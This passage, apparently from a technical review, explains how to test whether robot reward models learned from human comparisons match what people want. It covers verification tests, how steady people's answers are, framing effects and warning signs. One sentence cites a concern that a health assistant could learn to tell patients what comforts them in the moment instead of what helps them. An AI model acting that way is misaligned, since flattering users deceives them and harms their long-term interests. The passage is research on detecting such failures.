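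*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) compares a robot's path with a human's in simulated environments the robot hasn't seen, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point on one path lies from the nearest point on the other. This works if there is only one sensible path, but it would penalise a robot for taking an equally good route around the other side of an obstacle. Another option is to judge whole runs. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings of systems based on preferences between trajectories were more stable under resampling than rankings based on existing scalar scores.

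Checking norms takes many more runs, because violations should be rare. A robot that breaks a vase in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without breaking any. It takes about 300 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Even 300 clean runs may be weak evidence about the dangerous cases. If a vase blocks the shortest route in only 5% of layouts, about 15 of those runs will test such a layout, and 15 clean runs are compatible with an 18% breakage rate in those layouts. Designers should build these layouts deliberately and test the policy in them with extreme weights. MORAL's vase test left out the delivery reward when the judge tried to corrupt the policy, so a stricter test would include that reward and give it most of the weight.

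*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) shows that if a tester can only observe a robot's actions, no finite number of observations guarantees that it will always behave perfectly, because a robot that acts at random could have chosen correctly by chance every time.

### A driving test for robots

Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot acts rationally on some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. They can then test the reward with a few questions. The robot passes if it prefers the same trajectory as the person in every question.

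As in volume removal, each answer rules out the weights under which the person's rejected run would score higher.

Suppose an owner gives three answers about runs with different numbers of deliveries and people helped, and let w be the robot's weight on deliveries and 1 − w its weight on helping:

| Owner's answer | What it requires |
|---|---|
| (3, 0) over (0, 3) | w above 0.50 |
| (2, 0) over (0, 1) | w above 0.33 |
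| (0, 2) over (1, 0) | w below 0.67 |

The second question is redundant, because any robot that passes the first also passes it. The test therefore needs only the other two. The full method has four steps:

1. Collect the person's answers with an active learning method, which also estimates her weights.
2. Delete duplicate questions.
3. Delete questions where the two trajectories are worth nearly the same to her, so that the test doesn't fail robots for harmless differences.
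4. Delete redundant questions, using linear programming to find them.

In a small grid with an island, two questions are enough to prove that the robot's preferences are right. One checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and the other checks whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

The main experiment used a driving simulator and simulated people who answered 10 to 100 questions each. The best tests distinguished aligned from misaligned rewards with 100% accuracy, and one of these kept only six of the original 100 questions. Answers beyond the first 50 brought little further improvement.

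In a pilot with human answers, accuracy peaked at 72%. The researchers gave the answers themselves and decided which rewards counted as aligned by looking at one optimal trajectory for each. They call this labelling procedure unjustified, since a reward can produce a reasonable drive and still be wrong in situations the drive never reaches. The 72% therefore reflects errors in both the test and the labels.

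The test can also be too strict. A robot with w = 0.9 fails the third question above. But if its only options are full-time delivering and full-time helping, it will deliver, as an owner with w = 0.6 wants. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It arises because questions from the learning stage often compare two runs that a good robot would never choose. Testing a robot on the answers it learned from would be a more serious mistake. The robot would pass even if those answers misrepresented what the owner wants, so she has to supply new answers for the test.

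Another theorem in the paper shows that two specially built environments are enough to check a rational robot across all environments with the same states and reward, provided the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in both. No household could meet these conditions, but the result supports choosing test environments carefully over simply adding more.

Later work has mostly clarified what such tests can establish. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes behavioural tests as filters that show how a system acts only under the tested conditions. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines whether one system will satisfy new requirements drawn from a known population of requirements. This approach doesn't assume a single true reward, so it suits a group whose members have different values. Its guarantee covers only that population and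 doesn't establish that the population reflects what people want.

### Asking people whether they accept the result

Predicting someone's answers doesn't guarantee that she will like how the robot behaves. In Wilde's slider study, the predictions improved, but people's ratings of the robot's behaviour did not rise significantly.

A blind choice is more convincing evidence that the elicited preferences are right than a satisfaction score. Each person could watch unlabelled runs by her own policy and by one trained for somebody else, then say which robot she would keep. If 20 people do this, the chance that 15 or more pick their own policy by luck is about 2%. If they do no better than chance, the questions did little to fit the policies to them, even if everyone says they are satisfied.

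An owner may happily accept a robot that drives past everyone who needs help, so the people it drives past should have a say too. People's approval may also change later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a health assistant could learn to tell patients what comforts them in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

### How steady people's answers are

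All these checks use a person's answer as a measure of what she wants. The obvious way to test that measure is to ask her the same question again. No study seems to have measured how often people make the same choice when shown the same whole trajectories a second time, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of choice.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If a person picks the answer she usually prefers with probability q on every pair, her two choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. A perfect model would predict 80% of her choices. If she instead always makes the same choice on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on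 the rest, the agreement is again 68%, but a perfect model would predict only 68% of her choices. An accuracy of 90% on such data would be a reason to look for a leak between the training and test sets.

The study then tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", because "slightly better" judgements were too inconsistent. This removes noise but also makes the test easier.

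Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six pairs appeared in every session. In the second study, people chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but only 86–88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Scores on this measure run high, since someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would score about 59%.

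Wrong clicks explain little of this instability. When asked to confirm each choice, participants in the second study went back less than 2% of the time. Answers were less stable on pairs that people found difficult or took longer over. Models fitted to different sessions by the same person also made significantly different predictions. Since the order of the patients and their features changed between repeats, part of the instability may be an order effect. Some of it may also reflect real changes of mind, a possibility raised in the title of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). The lower stability on difficult pairs supports the concern that active selection favours pairs that people answer unreliably.

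Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. One person had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100. In 281 cases, someone had rated two harmful requests with the same meaning but different wording, and in 17% of those cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The researchers argue that some of these answers reflect no preference, and that people construct others on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

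Discarding the inconsistent raters can skew the results. In one of the datasets, the more consistent half rated content as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), in which people choose suitable actions for a robot, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose answers are more stable. If stability is correlated with particular views there too, this weighting favours those views.

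A consistency check also can't detect when people understand a value differently. The traveller who thinks of sustainability in terms of countryside will pass it, because they will call the city route more sustainable every time.

### What the question does to the answer

For trajectories, the best human evidence on framing comes from the delivery-van experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They varied the question, the training and what was on the screen. In the screen experiment, one group of 39 people saw the summed reward of each clip, another of 43 saw its regret, and a third of 42 saw only the clips. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but their answers moved significantly towards whichever number they saw. An interface that counts deliveries in the corner of the video may therefore make deliveries seem more important.

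The effect of wording is hard to predict. In a version where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how good a position the van ended up in, but the answers instead moved significantly towards regret.

There is less evidence on fatigue. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported significantly more trouble focusing than those who had learned to add up rewards. That doesn't show how many questions a person can answer before the quality of their answers drops. Designers could find out by repeating a few early questions at the end of the session. Swapping the sides of the two clips in the repeated questions would also check for order effects.

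As in Tung's user study, the researchers told participants what to value, so the answers don't show how people settle their own conflicts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research in which people who thought their answers would train a system overrode their own judgement so that it would learn better norms. An owner might likewise describe the robot she thinks everyone should have.

It is unknown whether answering 25 comparisons changes what a person wants. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to answer the questions or do something else, then letting both groups choose between finished robots a week later. No one appears to have done such a study for trajectories.

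### Language models as respondents

Using a language model instead of a person to compare trajectories avoids the problem of fatigue. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. This tested their algorithm, but it is not evidence that real members of those groups would answer the same way.

Before relying on a substitute, designers could compare its answers with those of the people it replaces, separately for each group and for pairs where values conflict. It should agree with a person nearly as often as she agrees with her own answers a few days later. Repeatability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If a language model supplies both the training answers and the test answers, the check is circular again.

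### Warning signs

Several of these failures look alike in a single accuracy figure. The following combinations of results help to separate them:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy overall, about 50% where values conflict | Most test pairs are easy | Compare with equal weights on the conflicting pairs |
| Accuracy above the limit set by people's own consistency | Training and test sets share trajectories or people | Split the data again and refit |
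| Good predictions, but different weights after each fit | Values that rise and fall together | Ask about trajectories that separate them |
| Accuracy stays low however many answers arrive | A missing value or the wrong answer model | Ask for reasons, and try another preference model |
| The imitating policy behaves well, but a newly trained one does not | A reward that holds only near the demonstrations | Compare rewards on a broader sample of steps |
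| Demonstrations score higher on the learned reward than the policy does | Poor training | Train longer before changing the reward |
| The policy scores higher, but people prefer the demonstrations | A wrong reward | Ask about the policy's own runs |
| Answers change when the clips swap sides | An order effect or a weak preference | Repeat the question and allow "can't choose" |
| Broken vases appear only at extreme weights | Too little weight on the rewards that carry the norm | Add a fixed penalty and test layouts with vases in the way |
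| Owners approve, but other people object | Only owners answered the questions | Collect comparisons from everyone affected |
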